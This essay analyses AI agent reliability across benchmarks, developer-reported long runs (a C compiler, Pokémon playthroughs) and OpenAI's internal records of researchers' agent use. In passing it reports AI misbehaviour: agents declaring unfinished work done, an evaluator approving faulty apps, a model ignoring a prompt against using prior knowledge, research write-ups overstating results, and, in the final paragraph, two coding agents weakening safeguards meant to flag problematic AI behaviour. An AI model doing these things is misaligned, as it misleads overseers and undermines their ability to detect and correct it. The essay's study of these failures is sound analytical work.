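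The researchers conclude that two years of large gains in capability produced only small gains in reliability, with moderate improvement on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed on some runs. They tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models know more ways to approach a task. Most agents coped well with failing tools, but many did worse when the researchers rephrased the request.

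The conclusion depends partly on how the researchers define reliability. For a task with success rate *p*, their score for consistent outcomes is

(2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup>.

On Rabanser and colleagues' measure of outcome consistency, an agent that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, and so does one that fails four times out of five. An agent that always fails gets a perfect score. They designed the measure to be independent of accuracy, so a model could improve from 20% to 80% on every task without any change in its score. Outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of their overall reliability score. Other parts include taking similar actions and using similar amounts of computing each time, which many users wouldn't care about if the result was right.

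METR's data give a more favourable picture of progress. In its original paper, the 80% horizon doubled about every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207, so agents' reliability on tasks of a given length improved at almost the same rate as their ability to do longer ones. This is compatible with the Princeton results, because agents can become much more successful at old tasks while remaining inconsistent on the hardest tasks they can do.

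Rabanser and colleagues' findings on confidence matter more for how much control an agent needs. Recent models' stated confidence came closer to their average success rate. But on GAIA, they didn't get noticeably better at telling which of their answers were right, and some of the newest got worse. An agent with this weakness is a poor judge of when to stop, check its work or ask for help, which is a reason to keep an outside check even on a capable model. But the study used only one scaffold per benchmark, so it can't show how much a check would have helped.

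*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tests models on elementary questions that people find easy, using both text and images. It groups the questions into families of four prompts to measure consistency across variants as well as repeated attempts. This extends pass^*k* from a single prompt to all four prompts in a family.

Comparing such a score with the score on single tries can help separate random slips from a lack of ability. Suppose a model answers 97% of prompts correctly. If its errors are independent, it will get all four prompts in a family right about 89% of the time. If it instead fails every prompt in a few families and none in the others, the figure will stay at 97%. Unless some variants are harder than others, a gap between the two scores therefore suggests slips that checking and retrying can fix.

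## Reports of individual long runs and what the scaffold supplied

Benchmarks rarely run an agent for days, so most of the evidence about the longest runs comes from the agents' developers. They choose which runs to publish, adjust the scaffold when it fails during a run, and seldom repeat a project without it. Their accounts can show that a model and a scaffold succeeded once, but not how often they would succeed again. The better accounts describe which decisions came from the model and which came from the scaffold or its developers, information that a benchmark score leaves out.

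### Sessions that start with no memory

A project that lasts for days won't fit in one context window, so the scaffold has to spread it over many sessions or keep compacting the history. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, from November 2025, describes what went wrong when Claude Opus 4.5 worked this way from a short request, such as building a copy of the claude.ai website. The model tended to attempt the whole app at once and run out of context in the middle of a feature. In the next session, it had to guess what the half-finished code was for. Later in a project, it would sometimes start a new session, see that some features were already in place, and declare the job done.

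To address this, Anthropic gave the first session its own prompt, which asked the model to write a start-up script, a progress log and a list of features. The list for the claude.ai copy had more than 200 entries, each with test steps and labelled as failing. In later sessions, the model read the log, worked on one feature at a time and left the code in good order. The model wrote the plan, but the scaffold made it do so before building anything. The list also gave the model a reason not to stop early in later sessions, because it showed how many features still failed.

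### A C compiler in two weeks

The best-documented long run produced a C compiler. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes how sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it in early 2026. Over two weeks, the agents wrote about 100,000 lines of code without internet access, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux kernel for three families of processor and passes about 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

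The scaffold was a loop of a few lines around Claude Code. Whenever a session ended, the loop started another with the same prompt in a fresh container (an isolated working environment). The prompt contained instructions to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of the work and carry on until the result was perfect. The agents had no intended way to end the project, though one accidentally killed its own loop.

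The two-week run took nearly 2,000 sessions. Even if all sixteen agents worked around the clock, the average session lasted less than three hours. Each session cost about $10 on average and produced about 70,000 tokens. So no agent held a plan in its context for the whole run, and each new session had to work out what to do next from the code, the test results and the progress notes.

Agents chose their own tasks, with no lead agent to assign them. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software rejected the second claim and that agent had to choose another. Most agents took the next obvious problem. This worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could pick a different one.

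Working in parallel stopped helping when the agents reached the Linux kernel, which was in effect a single huge test. All sixteen ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. They were stuck until Carlini found a way to divide the problem using GCC, a long-established C compiler. He used a new test program that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the selected files were fine. If it failed, the program could switch some of those files back to GCC to narrow down the fault. This let each agent work on different files.

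| Part of the work | What Carlini and the scaffold supplied | What Claude decided |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and design | A compiler that could build Linux, with a few design requirements | The detailed design and the code |
| Division of work | Claim files, the GCC comparison, and special roles such as removing duplicate code | Which bug or feature to take next |
| Checking | Test suites, and automatic tests to stop new code from breaking old | How to diagnose and fix a failure |
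| Memory | A shared repository and an instruction to keep notes | What to write in the notes |
| Restarts | A new session whenever one ended | Nothing |
| Human repairs | New tests whenever Carlini spotted a recurring mistake | Nothing |

Carlini put most of the effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. The tests had to be nearly perfect, because the agents would otherwise solve the wrong problem. They also had to suit a language model, so they printed only a few lines, to avoid filling the context window, and wrote the details to a file. Claude can't tell how much time has passed and would spend hours on testing, so the test program offered a fast mode that ran 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could recognise when it had broken something, but the samples differed between agents so that together they still covered everything.

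The finished compiler has serious gaps. Its assembler and linker, which turn its output into a runnable program, were still buggy, so the demonstration used GCC's. It also calls GCC to compile a small piece of code that Linux needs to start on x86 processors, because its own version exceeded 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. Even with all optimisations on, its output is less efficient than GCC's with all of them off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults but mostly failed, because new features and fixes kept breaking what already worked.

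The code is public, so outsiders can check it. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler project, was generally impressed. Lattner also concluded that design and stewardship become more important when writing code is automated. That matches the table, where Carlini provided most of the stewardship.

The model also mattered a great deal. Carlini had given earlier Claude 4 models the same project. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. Some of the later progress may have come from better tests. Results from compilers are also hard to generalise, because few kinds of software have decades of ready-made tests and a trusted program to compare against.

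### Parts that newer models no longer needed

Some of Anthropic's scaffolds went out of date within months. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to stop work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit, which Anthropic's engineers called "context anxiety". Compaction didn't prevent this, so they had the scaffold clear the context window and start a fresh agent with a written handover. Opus 4.5 didn't stop early in this way, and Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes the resets as "dead weight".

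In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic published a longer account of a scaffold for building web applications. A planner turned a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, a generator built the app, and an evaluator clicked through it like a user and sent back a list of faults.

| Part of the scaffold | Problem it addressed | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Context resets | Sonnet 4.5 stopped early as its context filled up | Removed for Opus 4.5 |
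| Sprints that each built one feature | Long builds lost their thread | Removed for Opus 4.6 |
| Evaluator | The generator praised its own mediocre work | Moved from every sprint to the end of the build for Opus 4.6 |
| Planner | The generator attempted too little | Kept |

The engineer asked Opus 4.5 to build a program for making simple video games, both with and without the scaffold. Without it, the model produced an app in which the game characters didn't respond to the controls. With the full scaffold, the game was playable, though a wall blocked part of the level. But the scaffolded run cost over twenty times as much, and there was only one run of each kind. The engineer didn't give the lone agent the same budget to test and repair its work, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the planner and evaluator from the effect of spending more.

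The evaluator also depended on human judgement. At first it found real faults but approved the work anyway. The engineer read its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions, repeating this several times before the grading was reasonable. A separate evaluator is still a language model, but the engineer found it much easier to make one sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work.

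The engineer first tried to simplify the scaffold by cutting a lot at once, but couldn't match the earlier results or tell which parts had mattered, and so began removing one part at a time. Opus 4.6 came out during this work. Without sprints, it worked coherently for over two hours on a music production program, in a run that took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator still found important gaps, such as that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and the record button didn't record anything.

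The engineer concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost when a task lies just beyond what the model can do reliably alone. Starace's GAIA results fit this, since the scaffold mattered most to Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. However, the engineer doesn't mention testing Opus 4.5 with only the sprints removed, so the older model may not have needed them either.

Anthropic later went further, advising developers to remove verification instructions written for earlier models because these instructions make Claude Opus 5 check its work too much, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a report from DeepLearning.AI. Newer models also summarise their own history better. Anthropic gave three models the same compaction set-up on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% however large its budget, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%.

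Anthropic has a commercial reason to say that its new models need less help, but it also sells scaffolding and has kept adding to the parts that no model can replace. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that originally kept the scaffold, the working files and the session record in one container, so the session was lost if the container failed. Anthropic moved the record outside, so that a new copy of the scaffold can use it to resume from the last event after a crash. The scaffold can also look up old messages that compaction removed from the model's context. All of this is execution support. In a 2026 talk summarised in AI Engineer's *Claude for long-horizon tasks* (2026), Anthropic's Lance Martin listed durable sessions and repairable memory among the things that long-running agents still need. He also listed independent verification, which is control logic.

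### Pokémon with maps and helpers

Many models have played the Pokémon games with many different scaffolds, so these runs show changes over time better than most. The player explores a large world, solves puzzles and wins badges in battles at "gyms" before a final series of fights. Finishing the game takes a person about 25 hours and requires thousands of decisions from a model.

In 2025 a software engineer unaffiliated with Google built a scaffold for Gemini 2.5 Pro to play Pokémon Blue. *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), the engineer's own description, lists extensive help. The model received screenshots with a grid overlay, data from the game's memory, and a text map that filled in as it explored. It could call one helper agent to find paths and another to solve boulder-pushing puzzles. Every 25 turns, a critic reviewed the last 100 actions and suggested what to do next. These helpers were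 also copies of Gemini, but the engineer chose which problems had a helper.

Gemini finished the game in May 2025. The engineer changed the scaffold during the run, and once told the model that it had to speak to a character twice to get a key. The engineer then restarted the game, left the scaffold unchanged during the new run, and asked viewers not to treat the project as a benchmark.

*Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, from Pokémon Yellow Legacy onward, the project replaced the specialised helpers with general tools for writing code, keeping notes and defining new agents. Gemini then built its own path-finders and battle advisers. It finished Yellow Legacy in August 2025 and Pokémon Crystal in November, though people continued to repair the scaffold between runs. The agent was stuck on one puzzle in Crystal for days because it had skipped a conversation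 that contained the hint it needed.

A model can also get stuck because of tools it builds for itself. In Yellow Legacy, Gemini kept overshooting a menu entry, so it deleted an old tool, wrote a new one, and added a permanent note that it must trust the new tool's output. But it called the tool in a format the scaffold didn't accept, and spent 1,003 turns, about three and a half hours, in the resulting loop.

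Claude took longer to finish Pokémon Red. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a navigation tool and data from the game's memory, and needed roughly 35,000 actions to get near the third gym. Opus 4.7 completed the game in May 2026. qingze's *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* reports that by then the scaffold's developer had removed a critic and some hints about the images, but had added tools for enlarging part of the screen and saving screenshots. Viewers of the stream mostly attributed the success to better vision, because earlier versions had been stuck for months on puzzles whose floor switches they failed to recognise. An agent that plans well may therefore still need a map because it can't read the screen.

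OpenAI's models improved as well. TweakTown's *ChatGPT-5 just beat Pokémon Red in record time for an AI* reports that GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in 6,470 steps and o3 in 18,184. GPT-5 also had a minimap, according to Mein-MMO's *ChatGPT has been playing Pokémon on the GameBoy for a week*. Step counts can't be used to rank models from different projects, because one scaffold may allow a single button press per step and another a long sequence.

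### Pokémon with little more than a screen

Karten and colleagues ran the closest thing to a controlled test. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two smaller models played Pokémon Emerald up to the third gym, at least three times with each of two scaffolds. The minimal scaffold supplied screenshots, buttons and a text map of the visible area. The second also had the model periodically review its recent actions and rewrite its own instructions, helpers, skills and notes.

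Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, typically reached 98% of the milestones with the minimal scaffold, at a cost of $215, and 100% with the self-revising scaffold, at $130, so for this model self-revision mostly saved money. Flash-Lite, the smallest model, fell from 20% of the milestones with the minimal scaffold to between 3% and 13% with the self-revising one. A model evidently has to be fairly capable before it can improve its own scaffold.

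In June 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed using only screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or data from the game's memory. Anthropic published no step count, cost, number of attempts or code, so the blogger qingze built a scaffold of about 800 lines to match Anthropic's description and ran Fable 5 once on a Chinese translation of the game. Each turn, the model saw one screenshot and its own notes, and could press buttons or rewrite the notes. Every 20 turns, the scaffold replaced the conversation with the model's summary of it.

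Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40, and qingze ended the run at turn 2,000. This confirms that the model can make steady progress under such conditions, but the first badge comes early in the game, well before the caves and puzzles that held up other models. In *Kimi K3 Plays Pokémon FireRed with Vision Alone*, qingze gave Kimi K3 the same scaffold and about the same number of actions. It won no badge and ended roughly where Fable 5 had been after 700 turns. Each model had only one run, so chance could explain some of the gap.

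The logs also showed that Fable 5 used prior knowledge of the game, although the prompt instructed it not to. At turn 78, it wrote down which city to visit, whom to talk to and what to collect, 141 turns before the game gave it the item. Part of its long-range plan thus came from training data, which probably contained many walkthroughs, rather than from the scaffold or planning during the run. The same problem affects every Pokémon run here, so finishing the game with less help doesn't show that a model could plan its way through an unfamiliar one. ARC-AGI-3 tests that better because its environments are unfamiliar.

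Across these projects, newer models finish with less help. Written memory is the part of the scaffold that has remained through every simplification, and models have become better at using it. After 14,000 steps of Pokémon, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had filled 31 files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillars, and was still in the second town. At the same point, Opus 4.6 had ten organised files and three badges. In the card game Slay the Spire, Anthropic found that note files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's. A stronger model can evidently gain more from execution support than a weaker one.

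Notes can still do harm. In an early trial of qingze's scaffold, a small model recorded in its notes that no direction of movement worked, then relied on that note instead of the screen for more than 1,800 turns. The prompt for Fable 5 therefore described notes as guesses to retest.

Anthropic's June announcement also includes a run on a problem with no walkthrough. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards, worked largely on its own for more than a week on a question in genomics. It assembled data on millions of cells from 138 animal species, then designed and trained a model to recognise cells that have the same function in distantly related animals. This model outperformed one recently published in *Science*, despite being a hundred times smaller. Anthropic describes the human contribution only as "high-level" input, which could mean a single instruction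 at the start or daily corrections.

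## Agents in real work: company records and staff tests

Anthropic's account of the genomics run does not make clear how much its researchers steered the model. Companies' records of how their own staff use agents are better for answering that kind of question, because they cover ordinary tasks, including failures, and can show when a person stepped in. These records are limited because researchers choose which tasks to give an agent, and usually nobody times a person on the same task.

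OpenAI has published the most detailed figures. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company's researchers used coding agents between January and August. In November, OpenAI published a second report with the same main title.

### How OpenAI counts a success

For the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify its researchers' tasks as successes or failures, and grouped the tasks by the time a person would probably have needed. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and plotted a success rate only where it had at least 50 sessions and 50 users.

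An AI judge can approve work that should fail, as the evaluator did when it at first kept approving faulty web apps. Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably removes many tasks that call for judgement and keeps those with a clear result, such as a passing test. Work that looks finished can also turn out to be wrong later. On 6 October, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model. A day later it withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A classifier given only the first day's work might have counted them all as successes.

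Success rates generally rose from January to July, but over the last six months covered, people still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

In November, OpenAI reported how often agents finished a task with no intervention, using an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these results:

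| Estimated human time | Completed without intervention, March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures can't be used to extend the September series, which also counted successes with human help. Together, though, the two reports allow a rough estimate of how much that help raises the success rate. If more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still involved an intervention in October, agents succeeded at more than 70% of such tasks overall, at least twice as many as they completed alone.

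OpenAI also announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can complete clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take an expert several days. The claim is compatible with the November figures, since an agent that completes a third of day-long tasks by itself will also complete some longer ones, but it is not a claim about reliability.

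### Watching a training run and writing serving code

Success rates differed even more between kinds of work. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded without intervention on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users.

Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, calls the second figure a 75% failure rate. This overstates how often agents failed, because the 75% includes tasks that an agent finished after a person corrected it.

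The gap probably has several causes. An agent that monitors a run compares measurements with expected values and reports anything odd. If most runs are healthy, it may often succeed by reporting that nothing is wrong. Monitoring can also run for a long time without much planning, as long as the scaffold keeps supplying new measurements. Serving code has to be fast as well as correct, and it has to fit into a large system that the agent may only partly know.

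OpenAI's staff have noticed a similar strength in troubleshooting. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal help channel also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. This evidence is informal, but it concerns real problems that people used to bring to colleagues.

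### Changes in what researchers delegate

OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents, so the rise from March to October can't be attributed to ability alone. The differences between kinds of work show how large this effect could be.

Suppose researchers delegated only monitoring code and serving code, and the agents' success rates stayed at 79% on monitoring and 25% on serving. If monitoring grew from one-fifth of the tasks to three-fifths, the average success rate would rise from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agents. That rise is nearly as large as the one OpenAI reported for two-to-four-hour tasks.

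Some shift did happen, though surely a less extreme one. In September, OpenAI reported that agent use had grown especially in monitoring and technical help. But it also found that researchers were delegating more high-level and long tasks. If the researchers also chose harder tasks of a given length as they came to trust the agents, the published rise would understate the improvement. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing success rates over time for each kind of work, or by running successive models on a fixed set of old requests.

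The figures also don't separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. Codex gained subagents and a way to set goals during 2026, and researchers used whatever version they had at the time. A success rate from October therefore reflects a newer model and scaffold than one from seven months earlier, and tasks chosen by people with seven more months of practice.

### Naam's comparison with benchmark forecasts

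Naam argues that this kind of record contradicts the best-known forecasts of AI progress, comparing 80% time horizons in company work with two kinds of prediction. The first converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, into a METR time horizon. The second is the original *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress.

| Prediction of the 80% horizon | Compared with OpenAI's internal horizon | Compared with Google's |
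|---|---|---|
| From ECI, for matching models | 33 times longer | 41 times longer |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times | 114 times |
| From ECI, for the frontier on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 times | 177 times |

Dividing 26.7 hours by the last two ratios gives horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam estimated the Google figure from data in the Gemini 4 Argon model card.

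OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check of the 12 minutes. Two success rates are enough to determine METR's curve. Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middles of the two bands (on a logarithmic scale), the October rates of 46% and 35% give a slope of 0.66 and a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours. The 80% horizon is then

2.2 hours × (1/4)<sup>1/0.66</sup> ≈ 16 minutes.

This is close to 12 minutes, which suggests that Naam's reading of the OpenAI data was reasonable. But both success rates are far below 80%, so the calculation extends the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes, where the curve may be wrong.

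Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, and concludes that the gap is widening. The same rough calculation for March gives an 80% horizon of 13 minutes, which also suggests slow growth. But the 50% horizon rose from 51 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling about every five months, compared with every 3.6 months in METR's benchmark trend.

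These growth rates are sensitive to small errors in the data. If agents had completed 15% of the longer tasks in March instead of 13%, the 80% horizon would have been 6 minutes that month and would have nearly tripled by October. The 50% horizon would have doubled every 3.6 months, matching METR's trend. Classifier error could easily account for a difference of two percentage points. The evidence that company horizons are short is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they are growing slowly.

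### How much of the gap is real

Naam addresses three objections in an addendum: that ECI may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and that some of the tasks may be impossible.

The objection to ECI is strongest against the ratios of 133 and 177. Naam's 26.7 hours is a prediction for 80% reliability. When Kinniment and colleagues measured public models on harder tasks in November, the best horizon was about the same, 27 hours, but at 50% reliability. Depending on the shape of the curve, that corresponds to between 2.7 and 8.7 hours at 80%, which is 10 to 32 times the 16 minutes at OpenAI. At 50%, the ratio is about 12, and neither side of the comparison needs much extrapolation. The frontier in September may have included models stronger than the public ones METR tested, which would justify a higher prediction, but OpenAI's researchers were not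 necessarily using those models. Naam's ratio of 33 for matching models is at the top of the 80% range and seems a fairer summary than 133.

The second objection is that Anthropic's models may be far ahead in real work, in which case horizons at OpenAI and Google would understate the frontier. This is hard to test. Naam points out that Anthropic hasn't released comparable data, and that it had METR redact the most compelling evidence from an outside assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Anthropic has published an index of how much of its AI research and development work Claude leads, which rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, as The Rundown AI reports. Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the index relies partly on Claude's own ratings. This index can't be converted into a time horizon. Even if Anthropic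 is ahead, that can't explain a gap between how OpenAI's models perform on benchmarks and at work.

Impossible tasks could matter more, since a researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or to make an idea work that can't. METR tries to remove broken tasks from its tests, but a company can't do that with its staff's requests. If more than 20% of requests at every length were impossible, no agent, however capable, could have an 80% horizon on the full set.

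The October figures can be recalculated for different shares of impossible tasks, assuming the same share in both bands.

| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon on the rest | 80% horizon on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 3.0 hours | 26 minutes |
| 20% | 4.1 hours | 44 minutes |
| 30% | 5.7 hours | 78 minutes |

If 30% of the requests were impossible, the 80% horizon would be almost five times longer. That could close most of the gap with the lowest benchmark figure, 2.7 hours, but not with the higher ones. The 30% share also seems high, since these researchers know the agents well and delegate to them every day.

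Errors in the estimated human times would shorten the 80% horizon too. If some quick tasks are placed in the longer band and some slow ones in the shorter band, the two bands' success rates will look too similar and the curve will be too shallow. With the same 50% horizon and a slope of 1 instead of 0.66, OpenAI's 80% horizon would be 33 minutes.

The ratios may also exaggerate how much harder the benchmark tasks are. Horizons of 9, 12 and 16 minutes all fall between 2 and 30 minutes, the range in which Fithian found METR's tasks almost equally hard for AI, so their differences mean little. If the same holds for company work, raising the horizon from 12 to 30 minutes would take only a small improvement but would cut every ratio in the table of predictions by more than half.

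Even so, a real difference probably remains after these corrections. Naam attributes it to benchmarks favouring clearly defined tasks, because a program has to be able to score them, whereas real work is messy. METR's early data support this. Transformer points out that no model in METR's original study succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks that take people a minute or longer. Those models are old, but the effect is unlikely to have reversed.

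Other differences skew the comparison in both directions. OpenAI's November figures don't count a task as an unaided success if a person stepped in, even when the agent would have recovered, while METR lets its agents carry on alone. METR's human times come from newcomers to a project, so if OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, OpenAI would count the same task as shorter. On the other hand, OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate and presumably avoid tasks they expect an agent to fail.

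The two measures can therefore be compared only to within a factor of several. That is precise enough to show that a 27-hour benchmark horizon doesn't mean an agent can take over half of a company's three-day tasks, but too rough to calculate a correction factor for forecasting real work from METR's graph. METR has warned against using its horizons that way, so Naam's criticism applies mainly to people who extend the graph to research work in general.

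### Research that needs a new idea

Staff tests avoid some of these problems because the people who set the task also judge the result and know what a good answer looks like. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six models, including the two strongest public ones, on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard for an employee, which is higher than that of most benchmarks because an employee's work has to be usable as well as correct.

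Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent one that people had developed and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both had the support they needed to run experiments. Their write-ups overstated what they had found, a serious fault in an agent that decides for itself when a project is finished. Two newer models came closer, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence about invention.

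Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions that other researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two projects are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the pattern matches Epoch AI's test and METR's judgement tasks, in the latter of which models could build an evaluation but not one that METR's staff found useful.

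OpenAI's researchers describe a similar division of labour. In interviews for the November report, they criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that the interviews covered, but said that Codex had helped produce key insights for the pretraining of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last. Agents may be catching up with people at producing ideas, but "helped" could mean anything from running the decisive experiment to proposing it.

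The companies' records conflict on how much of the planning people still do. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by phase of research and found that high-level planning made up only a minimal share of the tokens. According to the news site The Decoder, Anthropic stated in June that people make only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. Neither is a good measure of who plans. Planning will always look small when measured in text, because a decision to abandon a project takes one sentence and the code for the next one takes thousands of tokens. A percentage of decisions overstates the agents' share of the planning if it gives choosing a research programme the same weight as choosing which log file to read next. Both findings are consistent with people setting a few goals and agents making many smaller choices to reach them.

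### How often people step in

A person who corrects an agent does much the same job as control logic in a scaffold. A fall in the number of interventions may therefore mean that models can do more by themselves, but factors other than ability also affect that number.

In one example from Anthropic, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer intervened once, in response to that question. An agent that deployed the repair without asking would have needed fewer interventions, but few companies would consider it better.

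OpenAI's researchers now have less time to watch each agent. In mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. By October, the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day. A researcher who did nothing but supervise would have had about 19 minutes for each hour of agent time in August and about 10.5 minutes in October. For more than two-thirds of researchers, the average daily peak was at least four agents running at once.

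With so little attention per agent, people will miss some mistakes. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 40% of its runs. A supervisor who watches closely and catches three-quarters of these mistakes will step in on 30% of runs, and 10% will end with an uncaught mistake. A supervisor with six agents who catches only a quarter will step in on 10% of runs, and 30% will end with an uncaught mistake. The agent looks more independent in the second record, though it is the same agent and the finished work is worse.

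People may also step in less because they trust the agent more. Some of that trust comes from seeing it succeed, so it reflects ability, but some may come from habit or a deadline. Interruptions also fall, even if the model is unchanged, when the scaffold replaces requests for permission with an automatic classifier, as Claude Code's default mode does.

The choice of tasks can raise or lower how often researchers step in. A researcher who delegates only monitoring will rarely need to, while one who has learned what agents can do may start giving them harder work, correcting them more often but getting more done. This may be why OpenAI's researchers value agents that often can't finish a long task alone. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, but the answer makes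 sense if a few corrections can fix many of the failed runs.

*The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, used an automated pipeline to analyse Codex use outside OpenAI in the first half of 2026. More than 10% of users managed three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Users have become more ambitious, or more of them have at least tried something ambitious once, but these figures don't show whether the agents completed the work.

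Spending and running time have the same limitation, because an agent that repeats itself overnight without making progress adds to both. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents was worth $2,400 at list prices in October, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI says such increases could have several causes, including more expensive models, changes to the scaffold and more activity.

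The share of tasks completed without intervention is more informative than any of these, because it counts only uninterrupted runs that also produced a good result. It still depends on who judges the result. OpenAI reported on 20 October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, and such damage may not show up in the outcome of the task. A company could get a better estimate by having staff review a random sample of finished work without knowing which runs a person had corrected. If uninterrupted runs were as good as corrected ones, the company would have reason to think that its researchers were leaving the agents alone because the agents no longer needed help.
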